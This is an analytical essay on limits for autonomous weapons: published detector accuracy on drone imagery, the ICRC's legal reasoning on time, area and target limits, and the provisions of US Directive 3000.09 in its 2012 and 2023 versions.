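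In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO (2026) trained a detector on infrared drone pictures from three collections. Most of the pictures were taken from heights of 40 to 120 metres. The detector scored 63.3 on other pictures from those collections, 50.8 on a similar collection not used in training, and 25.6 on pictures taken from only 5 to 20 metres. When the researchers added real infrared pictures from the new settings to the training, the two lower scores rose to 67.5 and 52.3. Adding such pictures is therefore a remedy, but somebody has to collect them in the right conditions beforehand.

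A change of place can have a similar effect. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) compares vehicle detectors on aerial pictures of Utah. Those trained on pictures of Utah scored at least 25.7% higher than those trained on pictures of Selwyn, New Zealand.

Military pictures are harder to get. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of publicly available detector on new footage of people, tanks and other vehicles. The team included researchers from arms companies such as Kongsberg and Rheinmetall. The best score on aerial footage was about 27, and under stricter scoring no detector got above 10 on small objects. Some of the errors were harmless, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box drawn around it. Armies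 that train detectors on their own pictures should do better, and the team concluded that such training is still crucial. But *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) points out that large, representative military collections are often too expensive or impossible to obtain.

Detectors are also improving. *LiG-DETR* (2026) presents a new design for detecting objects in aerial images. Its average score was 29.1 across sunny, dusk, foggy, night and rainy conditions absent from its training data, 5 points higher than a strong competitor. This is real progress, but the score is still low.

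These scores do not measure *q*. Liezenga and colleagues put tanks and civilian cars into a single vehicle class, and Eker and colleagues also used one class for all vehicles. A low score may also come mostly from missed objects, which would make a weapon less effective without making it strike more civilians. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, counted missed objects and false alarms separately for general-purpose detectors with no aerial training. The detector with the best overall score found 21,408 objects and raised 47,058 false alarms. Another detector, with differently worded prompts, raised only 160 false alarms but missed almost 98% of the objects. An army could choose a cautious detector, but many of its drones would then come down without finding anything.

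Showing that *q* is small takes a lot of testing. If a weapon meets *n* look-alikes in independent trials and strikes none, testers can be 95% confident that *q* is below about 3/*n*. They would therefore need about 300 encounters without a mistake to show that *q* is below 0.01, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.0001. The military footage that Liezenga and colleagues used contained 5,269 marked vehicles, many of them probably the same vehicle in successive frames. Even 5,269 independent encounters would be too few to show that *q* is below 0.0001, the value most needed for the large zone, and the result would hold only for the conditions of the test.

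A commander can't easily judge those conditions by eye. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that look for missing people in drone pictures, with settings fixed in clear weather as they would be on a real mission. On one of the two picture collections, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people in simulated rain that they had found in clear conditions. Simulated smoke and dust reduced the contrast of the pictures by almost the same amount, yet one detector still found 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

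In simulated dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody, and in 300 real night pictures they found 2 of 759 people. A detector that misses everyone in a picture gives the same output as it would for an empty field, so nothing warns of the failure. A weapon that relied on such a detector to hold fire when people were near the target would attack as if nobody were there. Infrared cameras would help at night, but the detector would need to be trained on infrared pictures. If a six-hour limit starts two hours before sunset, an ordinary camera will be searching mostly in the dark, so the commander needs to choose when the period starts as well as how long it lasts.

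## What does the Red Cross ask for, and how does it derive it from the law?

A commander who activates a weapon with no communications link has to forecast what it will meet, and such forecasts soon go out of date. The ICRC argues that the law still requires a forecast for every strike the weapon might make. Most of what the ICRC asks of governments would help make these forecasts possible. It wants time and area limits together with human supervision, though since 2024 it has also accepted some weapons that nobody can supervise or switch off.

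### From human control to a list of rules

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and since 2015 it has urged states to agree on limits. At first it mentioned time and area limits mainly as something militaries already used. The ICRC (2016) listed them among existing controls, alongside procedures for switching a weapon off. It also noted that crews fire many partly autonomous missiles and torpedoes into a particular area, where the sensors take over. Some weapons, it added, including loitering munitions, are less restricted in time or space.

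Over the next few years the ICRC's papers focused on human control. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) bases the need for such control on both law and ethics. In March 2019 the ICRC told the UN expert group that a "human-centred" approach must guide any limits on autonomy. It also set out the ethical case at that meeting (ICRC 2019). One ethical concern is mercy. A person watching a target can decide to hold fire even when the law would allow a strike. Once an unsupervised weapon is active, nobody can make that choice, even if the weapon's use is limited in time and area.

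In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) proposed practical measures for human control. Some restrict the weapon, including its targets and the time and area in which it may operate. Others keep civilians out of its surroundings, or let a person watch it and intervene. The researchers doubted that limits on the weapon would be enough on their own. Such limits "would not be a substitute" for the judgements that the law requires of people, and could at best support them. Supervision seemed necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments.

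The ICRC (2021) then called for new binding rules, after years of leaving open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. Its recommendations, issued in May, come to six demands:

- a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- limits on the types of target, for example to military objectives by nature
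- limits on the duration, area and scale of use
- limits on the situations of use, for example to places without civilians
- effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate in time

The ICRC wanted to limit the duration, area and scale (number of strikes) of use so that users could better foresee the effects, circumstances would have less chance to change, and supervision would be easier. The last reason matters only if somebody is supervising, so at this stage the limits were meant to work alongside live control. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the recommendations, the debate would turn to what terms such as "unpredictable" mean.

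In March 2024 the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* put the demands into draft treaty language, with an exception for weapons that nobody can switch off. The position paper of October 2025, which the ICRC reissued that December, gives the legal reasoning at length. By August 2026 the UN expert group had a draft of its own. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accepts that draft as a basis for negotiating a treaty, but asks the group to add the ban on targeting people and to restore the limit to military objectives by nature, which earlier drafts had contained.

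### The argument in four steps

The ICRC reasons roughly as follows:

1. Only people can apply the law. Some of its rules address "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and those people answer for the result. Machines can take measurements, but someone has to judge whether an attack is lawful in its particular setting.
2. After activation, nobody chooses the target, the time or the place of a strike.
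3. The user must therefore judge beforehand, and must do so for every strike that could happen, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any moment of the period. The judgement has to allow for changes that the user could reasonably foresee.
4. Nobody can do this unless only a few things can happen. The weapon and its surroundings therefore need strict constraints.

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon has to judge every strike it might make, rather than the single strike of an ordinary attack, and one foreseeable unlawful strike is enough to make the activation unlawful. For the drone limited to two kilometres of road for ten minutes, the commander has to be confident that whatever matches the target profile there will be a lawful target, and that no strike will do excessive harm to people nearby. If the zone becomes a valley and the period six hours, the standard stays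 the same but the commander has far more possible strikes to check. The purpose of time and area limits in this argument is to keep the possible strikes few enough to judge.

The ICRC asks for a reasonable degree of certainty that strikes will be lawful, without giving a percentage. This is less strict than a literal duty to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" are lawful, which would rule out every autonomous weapon because every detector makes some mistakes. In the earlier example, nobody could be reasonably certain about the 50-kilometre square of farmland, where a wrong strike was almost inevitable. Lawyers could disagree about the two-kilometre square, where the risk over 15 minutes was about 3%.

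The ICRC does not propose a maximum number of square kilometres or hours. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the permissible area and duration depend on the weapon and the place, among other things. Varying the limits is sensible, because a city is much more crowded than a desert, but it leaves the user to decide how large an area is acceptable.

### What counts as one attack?

Many of these rules apply to "attacks". The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but doesn't specify when an attack begins or ends. This matters much more for a weapon that searches for an hour and hits five tanks than for a rifle shot.

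The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack and holds that each attack begins when the user activates the weapon. The weapon in the example would therefore carry out five attacks that all began at the same moment. This reading places the legal judgement at the last moment when a person can make it, and it stops the user from treating unrelated strikes as a single attack.

Boulanin and colleagues also hold that the attack begins at activation, because from then on anything in the area that matches the target profile is in danger, even if the weapon has not yet detected it. They compare this with a mine. In a 1982 survey, members of an international society of military lawyers generally felt that a mine amounts to an attack as soon as it directly endangers someone.

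SIPRI (2021) lists several other points at which an attack might begin: when engineers or soldiers program the target profile, when the weapon reaches its area and starts to search, or when it picks out a particular object. A 2019 US working paper that SIPRI quotes went furthest from the ICRC's view. The paper suggested that activating a weapon might not be an attack at all, and that firing one might be only part of an attack.

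If an attack began only when the weapon selected its target, the legal assessment would have to be made when no person was involved. The ICRC treats this as a reason to say that the attack begins at activation. But its reasoning assumes that only people can make the assessment, so a government that would let software do it has less reason to agree. Counting the attack from activation also makes the attacker's duty to cancel an unlawful attack last for the entire search instead of only the last few seconds.

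Treating the whole operation as a single attack would have the opposite drawback. A commander could weigh the military gains from all the strikes against the total civilian harm, and one terrible strike could go unnoticed in the total. The Protocol already forbids attackers to treat clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. SIPRI asks whether this means that a weapon may not pursue several distinct targets on one mission without fresh authorisation, and finds no settled answer. It is also unclear whether an operator who changes the target profile in mid-flight starts a new attack. If so, the operator presumably has to make a new legal assessment, whereas resuming a suspended attack may not require one.

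### Distinction: the bus that changes sides

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A civilian vehicle that an army uses to carry soldiers to the front meets this test only during that use, though it looks the same on camera afterwards. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the weapon strikes.

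A short time limit helps here because the bus has fewer chances to change roles between activation and strike. But if two identical vehicles are on the same road at the same moment, one carrying soldiers and the other families, a short time limit doesn't protect the families, and neither does a smaller area that still contains both vehicles. Only a limit on the type of target addresses this problem, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, military radars, fighter jets and warships.

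The ICRC gives two reasons for choosing this category. The status of such objects is fairly stable, so a judgement made at activation will probably still hold at the strike. Such objects are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect the signature of a particular military submarine. But a weapon set to detect utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of people fleeing the fighting.

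The restriction would greatly change current practice. The drone on the road could look for tanks but not for trucks in general. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, the drone was reportedly looking for propane tanks at a petrol station. Propane tanks are not military objectives by nature, so the attack would have broken the ICRC's proposed rule however small the area was.

A burnt-out tank that villagers are stripping for scrap may still match the target profile, although destroying it again would bring no advantage. The ICRC allows for such cases by calling the status of objects like tanks less variable, rather than fixed.

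The limit also goes further than existing law, which allows an army to attack a requisitioned truck while it is carrying soldiers. Under the limit, an army whose enemy moves mostly in pickup trucks would lose much of the use of its autonomous weapons. In 2026 the ICRC described the prohibitions and restrictions it wanted as additional to existing law, and this limit fits that description. It follows from the law only in the loose sense that it makes violations less likely.

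By contrast, the ICRC presents its troop carrier example as a matter of existing law. If a user activates a weapon against a type of enemy troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it too, the ICRC considers this an indiscriminate attack. The same is true if the user doesn't know what else might trigger the weapon, because that amounts to firing blind.

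Users therefore have to understand the weapon's sensors as well as the area where it will operate. The ICRC compares this with the use of ordinary guided bombs, where the crew need to know that smoke can defeat laser guidance and spoofing can defeat GPS. A commander who sends out a drone at dusk without knowing that its detector fails in the dark has not met this standard, even if the drone is confined to a small area.

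Weapons that target people raise a problem that almost no time limit could solve, because a person's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder it and shoot. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since states including Belgium and France read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently, and the law protects them in every case. The ICRC adds that a large swarm of such weapons could strike wounded or surrendering people until nobody is left alive, which might violate the ban on fighting without sparing survivors.

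It proposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it says would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed them. If the Ukrainian developer's account of drones killing Russian soldiers in a test is right, states may already be losing that chance.

### Proportionality: one radar or a whole air defence

A tank in an empty field and a tank beside a clinic match the same target profile, but striking them would do very different amounts of harm. The user doesn't know which tank the weapon will find, and the military advantage may change before the strike. So the user has to judge in advance that no strike the weapon could make would be excessive.

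The ICRC includes indirect harm that the user could reasonably foresee, such as the effects of damaging infrastructure civilians depend on. This makes assessing the harm almost impossible in a city, because civilians are near almost every possible target and a single strike can cut off water or power to many other places. This is the main reason the ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether and to limit the number of strikes in one operation.

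There is a long-running dispute about how much an attacker may count as military advantage. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have insisted on considering the attack as a whole rather than isolated parts of it, and the US military's law of war manual takes a similar position. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that are really parts of one attack. It gives the example of loitering weapons launched against enemy radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system. Destroying one radar may achieve little if others nearby cover the gap, but destroying them all may leave the system without radar coverage. The commander may therefore value each strike by what it contributes to the whole attack.

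But several strikes count as one attack only if together they form a finite event with defined limits and share a common aim. An order to destroy any tank that appears in a valley before dark has no aim beyond wearing down the enemy. Its time and area limits bound the operation, but on the ICRC's reading they don't make the strikes one attack. The commander would have to justify the harm from each strike by the value of the one tank it targets.

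### Precautions: why orders given beforehand are not enough

The ICRC holds that the duty to take precautions includes collecting up-to-date information until the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It concludes that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after it has begun. A time and area limit is such an instruction, so this is the passage in the position paper that counts most directly against letting one replace live control.

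Much then depends on what is feasible, which in law means practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations. The ICRC applies this test to the choice of weapon, so a user cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon doesn't allow it. If it was feasible to use another weapon that would let a person intervene or warn civilians, the law may require the user to choose that one. When the choice is between two autonomous weapons, the law may require the one that people can switch off.

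An army under heavy jamming can argue that no radio-controlled drone would reach the target, though it should still consider a fibre-optic drone, artillery with an observer, or waiting. That argument isn't open to an army that is only short of pilots. But the ICRC writes only that the law "may" require the alternative weapon, and commanders will reply that a shortage of pilots is a military consideration too.

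### Readings that ask for less

Many of the ICRC's opponents agree that users must foresee what their weapons will do. They disagree about whether a person has to make the legal evaluations and whether anyone has to stay in contact with the weapon afterwards.

On the more permissive view, the only limit is technical. If a weapon can reliably tell lawful from unlawful targets in the expected conditions, nobody needs to supervise it after activation. If it can't, human supervision compensates until engineers fix the weakness. SIPRI cites American, Russian and Australian papers for this approach, and Boulanin and colleagues cite the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. States including Switzerland and Venezuela hold the stricter view that the law requires human value judgements however good the technology becomes.

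Military lawyers do not all take the same side. Boulanin and colleagues also cite Schmitt and Thurnher as saying that statistical tools cannot replace a person's decision about proportionality, and SIPRI credits Thurnher with suggesting that the duty of precautions may restrict autonomous weapons more than the other rules do. In practice, both sides accept some control over the weapon's settings and surroundings, and some through human interaction with it. They would probably agree about a missile-defence gun at sea but disagree about a drone that hunts trucks, even if it had an excellent detector.

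Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that software may come to follow the law better than frightened or tired soldiers do. The ICRC calls this the wrong comparison because people use the weapon in both cases, and the difference is whether they have picked the targets they strike. This is a good reply when the alternative is a piloted drone, but it is weaker when the alternative is artillery fire into a line of trees, since the gunners don't pick out individual vehicles either.

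States have mostly avoided detailed positions on how early a commander may make the legal assessment. According to SIPRI, the dominant view is that it depends on the surroundings. A commander can make the assessment well in advance in a static place without civilians, but must make it shortly before force is used in a busy one. This fits the fact that information goes out of date faster where more is changing, but it doesn't give commanders a specific time limit.

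Some states use areas differently. SIPRI describes "kill boxes", defined zones of heavy fighting in which these states may presume that any person or object is a legitimate target. The boundary then helps to define the target, whereas in the ICRC's scheme it only confines the weapon. A commander who confused the two could draw a zone, declare everything in it hostile and claim to have exercised human judgement. Critics question whether location alone can ever satisfy the rule of distinction. Targeting by location alone would also be hard to reconcile with the duty, in the ICRC's scheme, to consider who might enter the zone after activation.

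The dispute over supervision is mainly about what the duty to cancel an attack requires. Venezuela and a group of nine states that includes Austria, Brazil and Germany have read it as an indirect requirement to keep the weapon under some form of direct supervision. Other states object that this could outlaw "fire and forget" missiles, which armies already use and cannot recall after launch. They add that a supervisor may be too slow to help in a fight at machine speed, and that an automated air-defence system may sometimes take precautions better than a person.

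Some governments think that existing law and national measures are enough. The ICRC partly agrees, since it believes that a rigorous legal review of each new weapon should already produce many of the limits it wants. It still argues for a treaty, largely because states interpret the existing rules so differently. An American and an Austrian reviewer, for example, could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same drone needs a supervisor.

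### When nobody can switch the weapon off

The ICRC says a person should be able to supervise, intervene and deactivate the weapon "to the maximum extent feasible". Where states and armies can't feasibly provide such a supervisor, it would require the weapon to have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation. This exception is in the ICRC's 2024 submission but was not in its May 2021 recommendations. The submission also asks for a back-up that makes the weapon inoperable when an essential part, such as a battery, permanently runs out. The weapon should stop working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose its user launched it for.

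According to the submission, the law requires human control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not always direct control over the weapon itself. A user who has confined those effects tightly enough before activation can therefore do without a live link to the weapon. This comes close to the strongest claim for time and area limits, that a well-chosen limit can replace live control.

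The obvious difficulty is the duty to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful. Suppose a drone with no link to its operator is hunting tanks in an empty valley for one hour, and after ten minutes a column of refugees comes over the pass. A pilot with a working link would see them and call off the attack. A self-destruct timer would end the attack when the hour is up, but it can't respond to the refugees' arrival, so it doesn't fulfil the legal duty of the person in charge.

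It is less clear whether the commander has then broken the law. The duty applies when it "becomes apparent" that the attack is unlawful, and it requires only what is feasible. A commander with no pictures may never learn about the refugees. If an observer reports them by radio, the commander still has no way to stop the drone. On a narrow reading, neither case is a violation, and an army could escape the duty by deliberately using weapons that it can neither monitor nor stop. The ICRC's argument about the choice of weapon largely closes this gap, because the commander must first justify using a weapon that nobody can stop.

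Fire-and-forget missiles show that a weapon can be lawful even if nobody can recall it. But such a missile may be in the air for only a minute or so, which leaves little time for anything to change. Like the comparison with artillery, the comparison with these missiles supports allowing brief periods without control but gives little support for long ones.

The ICRC accepts time and area limits in place of live human control, but only under conditions that would leave a supervisor with little to do. The weapon may attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, a limited number of times, within a limited period and area, and where no civilians are present. The ICRC suggests that such places might include the high seas far from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, or a fenced military compound. It would not accept the weapon on a road that ambulances and farm trucks use, even with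 a self-destruct mechanism.

The ICRC has changed the wording of those conditions, which affects how strict they are. In its 2024 submission, it asked users to avoid "concentrations" of civilians, which might still allow a drone with no communications link to hunt tanks among scattered farms. In its 2025 position paper, it asks for situations where civilians are not present, which would rule this out. The submission would also require the self-destruct mechanism on any weapon that doesn't allow a person to intervene, without saying that intervention must be infeasible. A manufacturer could take that as permission to leave out the antenna even where intervention would be feasible. The closing list in the 2025 paper allows the exception only where intervention is infeasible, but an earlier passage keeps the looser wording.

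Neither version settles what should happen when a drone has a link at launch but loses it during the mission. The submission ties deactivation to the end of the weapon's military purpose. Jamming doesn't end that purpose, so a jammed drone could presumably keep searching for targets until its time ran out. A stricter treaty could require the drone to deactivate as soon as the link fails. This would protect the duty to cancel an attack, but it would make the drone useless under jamming, which is when armies most want it.

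## What does US Directive 3000.09 require?

The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required engineers who put a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle to design it so that it would not choose new targets if communications failed. The version that replaced it in January 2023 has no such rule, but it limits the area in which weapons may engage as well as the time. Because the directive is department policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress or the agreement of any other country.

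### The 2012 and 2023 versions

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the original directive in November 2012. According to the campaign group Human Rights Watch, no other country had published so detailed a policy. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed the replacement. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the policy, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. Most of the structure stayed the same, but several changes affect weapons that work without a communications link.

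| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on engagements | A timeframe | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that weapons keep to the limits | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Lost link on an uncrewed vehicle | A semi-autonomous weapon must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Supervised defensive weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles on the spot | Also those defending them from elsewhere over a network, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
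| Changes that send an approved weapon back to senior review | No list | New algorithms, missions, environments, targets or enemy countermeasures, if substantially different |
| Waiver for urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

The lack of a rule on lost links in the 2023 text matters less than it seems to. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, a drone that searched for its own targets when jammed did not qualify as semi-autonomous, so it needed senior approval. It still needs that approval under the 2023 text, because a weapon with any autonomous mode can't use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. Neither version requires an approved autonomous weapon to stop when its link fails.

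### The clause on time and area

The limit is in the two sentences of paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b). The first covers what a weapon should do, and the second covers what happens when it can't.

Testing, training and tactics must give "sufficient confidence" that weapons will keep to their limits. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this softer than the earlier "ensure". No test can guarantee that a weapon will keep to its limits, so the new wording is arguably more accurate, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so another document may give a figure.

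The directive requires weapons to "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area", but its glossary doesn't define "engagement". If the word covers only the attack on one target, a drone could search for six hours and then dive for 20 seconds, and the time limit would apply only to the dive. This reading would defeat the purpose of the clause, since a commander who wants an attack to be over by noon presumably wants the search to be over by then too. The clause also doesn't distinguish the area where a weapon may strike from the area where fragments may land.

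The 2023 text adds "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". These could include daylight, weather, the presence of civilians or a maximum number of strikes. This is useful because some of the worst failures have little to do with time or area, such as a detector that fails to detect people at dusk. But the department decides which constraints are relevant and could decide that none are.

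All these limits must be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The clause sets no other standard and specifies no number of hours or square kilometres. If its commander intended it, a drone can search for targets along two kilometres of road for ten minutes or across half a province for a day and comply in either case.

A commander's intentions can also be narrower than a boundary, as with the swarm sent against a tank formation that had since scattered. But software can compare a drone's position only with stored coordinates. The commander's other intentions don't affect the drone unless somebody turns them into settings before activation.

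If a weapon can't stay within the limits, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input "before continuing". Getting input requires a working link, so a drone with no antenna can only terminate the engagement, and one that requests input must not continue unless an operator responds.

This duty begins only when the weapon can't stay within its limits. Suppose a drone loses its link two minutes into a ten-minute period, but its clock and navigation still work. It can still complete an engagement within the permitted area and period, so under this clause it may keep searching for targets for the remaining eight minutes with nobody monitoring it.

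Another part of the directive seems to require more than this. It incorporates the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can deactivate a drone that has no radio. The department could answer that the drone's own shutdown mechanism is enough, since the principle doesn't require a person to do the deactivating. That mechanism would work if the drone detected that it had left its area, but not if it mistook a farm truck for an army truck, because its software would register no error.

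### Two senior reviews

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

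Each review has its own list of things the officials must verify. For the first review, paragraph 4.1.c(2) repeats the time and area limit almost word for word. The weapon must be designed to complete engagements within the intended timeframe and area, and otherwise to terminate them or get more input. At this stage most of the evidence is on paper, because formal development has not begun.

Two additions made to the same list in 2023 bear on limits set in advance. Officials must now check that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". The wording on human judgment also changed. In 2012 officials had to check that the design allowed "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force", and they now look for this judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A person who sets a boundary before launch is exercising judgment in planning,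 so the new phrase makes it easier to argue that nobody has to watch the attack.

The list for the second review, in paragraph 4.1.d, doesn't mention time or area. The 2012 list didn't either, so the 2023 drafters added the area limit to the first review's list but not to this one. Before fielding, officials must still verify that testers have assessed the weapon's performance and reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. They must also verify that somebody will monitor changes in where and how forces use it, and that lawyers have completed a review. A drone that crossed its geofence in trials should fail the reliability check. The general clause in paragraph 1.2.a also applies.

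These provisions probably cover whether the boundary works but are less likely to cover its size. Reviewers at the second review do not have to ask whether the area has grown since the first, and on many weapons the area is a setting that a user can change in seconds.

### Weapons outside the directive or the review

Some weapons are exempt from the whole directive, including its time and area clause. They include mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator steers by hand. The glossary doesn't define "mine", so it could be unclear whether the exemption covers a drone that lands beside a road and waits for a vehicle to pass. The directive also applies only within the Department of Defense, so it doesn't bind foreign buyers of American weapons. Human Rights Watch points out that it also leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

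Other weapons must satisfy the time and area clause but do not need the senior reviews. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may engage equipment but not people. The 2023 version widened this exemption, according to *NOTEWORTHY*, a set of notes on the new text (Scharre 2023). Under the 2012 version, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it defended, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. It can now be elsewhere on a network, in which case the supervisor depends on the link.

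A supervised weapon may now also defend an uncrewed boat or vehicle without senior review. Scharre notes that this exemption lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks. An uncrewed boat on patrol might therefore engage approaching vessels even when there is plenty of time to ask a person. The operator must still be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon system fails, and the directive lists jamming among the causes of failure. Under a strict reading, a weapon shouldn't qualify if an enemy can jam its link to the supervisor, though the department may not read the directive so strictly.

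Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, including homing missiles whose crews follow procedures to keep other targets out of the seeker's acquisition basket. The directive sets no minimum probability that these procedures will succeed and no maximum size for the basket. In practice, the requirement still limits the basket's size, because a larger basket is more likely to contain something other than the intended target. The basket could be quite large over an empty sea but would have to be very small on a busy road.

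For the exemption, the directive accepts a particular formation as a "specific target group" but not a general class of vehicle, such as "all enemy trucks". If an operator could select a whole class, every drone with a target profile would be attacking targets that a person had chosen, and none would need senior review. Somebody has located a particular formation and can find out what is around it, but the vehicles in a general class may be parked next to a school or not be in the area at all.

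In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews at the request of any of the four officials who take part in them. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for waivers or require their publication. Paragraph 1.2.a still applies, so a weapon fielded under a waiver must keep to a time and area limit, but no senior official has to verify that it can.

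The 2012 waiver expressly left the legal review in place. The 2023 waiver covers the whole section on senior review, including the items that require officials to verify that a legal review has taken place. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out the legal review, so the change probably removes only the requirement to verify it.

### A wide search box in the review

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that hunts enemy trucks for up to six hours over a 50-by-50-kilometre square of farmland. The drone carries one warhead and no radio.

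The Army first has to decide which rules apply. The drone is autonomous because its targets are a class of vehicle, trucks, and no operator has selected a specific one. Because it is also neither defensive nor supervised, it needs both senior reviews.

The Army has little difficulty meeting the time and area clause at the first review. It shows that the software will not begin a dive near the edge of the square or the end of the six hours, and that the drone will destroy itself if its navigation fails. Searching 2,500 square kilometres is consistent with the commanders' intentions because they intend the drone to search that whole area.

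The check on risks to non-targets is much harder to pass. Under the illustrative numbers used earlier for a square of this size, about 70% of the drone's strikes would hit the wrong thing. A careful official would reject the drone on this ground, and a lawyer might well too. But the check requires only that the design and the planned use "account for" such risks, again "consistent with commander and operator intent", and it sets no acceptable level of risk. The Army could argue that it had accounted for the risks by promising a better detector and a study of civilian traffic.

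Suppose instead that the Army proposes using the drone against missile launchers in a nearly empty desert, and the officials approve it at both reviews. If the Army later wants to use it against trucks over farmland, it has to go through both reviews again because the environment and the targets have changed substantially. Scharre calls this rule "particularly consequential", with good reason, since the place and the target matter at least as much as the size of the permitted area. New software also requires new tests, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as an example of a change that would require retesting.

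If the Army stays in the desert but doubles the sides of the search square and the length of the search period, it is less clear that a new review is required. The directive's list of changes that require one includes neither area nor duration. Officials could, and probably should, treat a much larger search as a new mission, but the directive doesn't oblige them to.

In a war, the deputy secretary could waive both reviews. The drone would then go to the front with its boundary and timer, even if the Army had not finished testing it.

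### Two readings of the limit

Scharre concludes from the new clause that the department "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". The text supports this. A drone ordered to fly until it found a tank, with no limit on where it searched, would violate the clause, and the waiver wouldn't exempt it. Horowitz's comment that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon is compatible with this reading, because the same drone would be acceptable if its orders set a boundary. But ruling out unbounded weapons is a modest restriction, since fuel already limits how long and how far almost any drone can fly.

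Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also welcome the area limit in a joint review, but they criticise other parts of the directive. Its central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither version specifies what level is appropriate or who decides. Senior officials can approve weapons that target people, which the two organisations want to ban. Officials can also waive the directive's weapons reviews, and the public doesn't learn the results.

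They also object that the 2023 text drops several references to "control", a word that American diplomats have resisted in international talks. A defence official told them that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. A commander who studies a road, draws a boundary and sets a timer for a drone with no link has exercised judgment, perhaps well. But the commander cannot change what the drone does once it is active, and so has no control over it in the ordinary sense. A policy that requires only judgment can therefore accept a time and area limit in place of live control much more easily than one that requires control.

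One criticism, that the 2023 directive leaves out harm to civilians who were not themselves the target, seems overstated. The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which the 2012 text defined as force "resulting in damage to" unintended people or objects, and the 2023 text defines as force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition excludes deaths like those of the three people killed near the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, but it expressly includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The official said that the department had meant to broaden the definition.

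Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to trust the three officials who review proposals. The directive sets no numerical limit on time or area, which lets them allow wider limits at sea than in a town. This does little harm if they scrutinize the proposed limits, but if they don't, nothing in the time and area clause will stop a bad proposal.

### What is public about approvals

Outsiders can't judge how hard the officials' questions are. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The department may have built no weapon of the relevant kind, or it may have classed every candidate as semi-autonomous or defensive. Since 2023 it has had to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, which Scharre compares to adding a box to tick in the purchasing process. The directive doesn't require the department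 to publish these documents.

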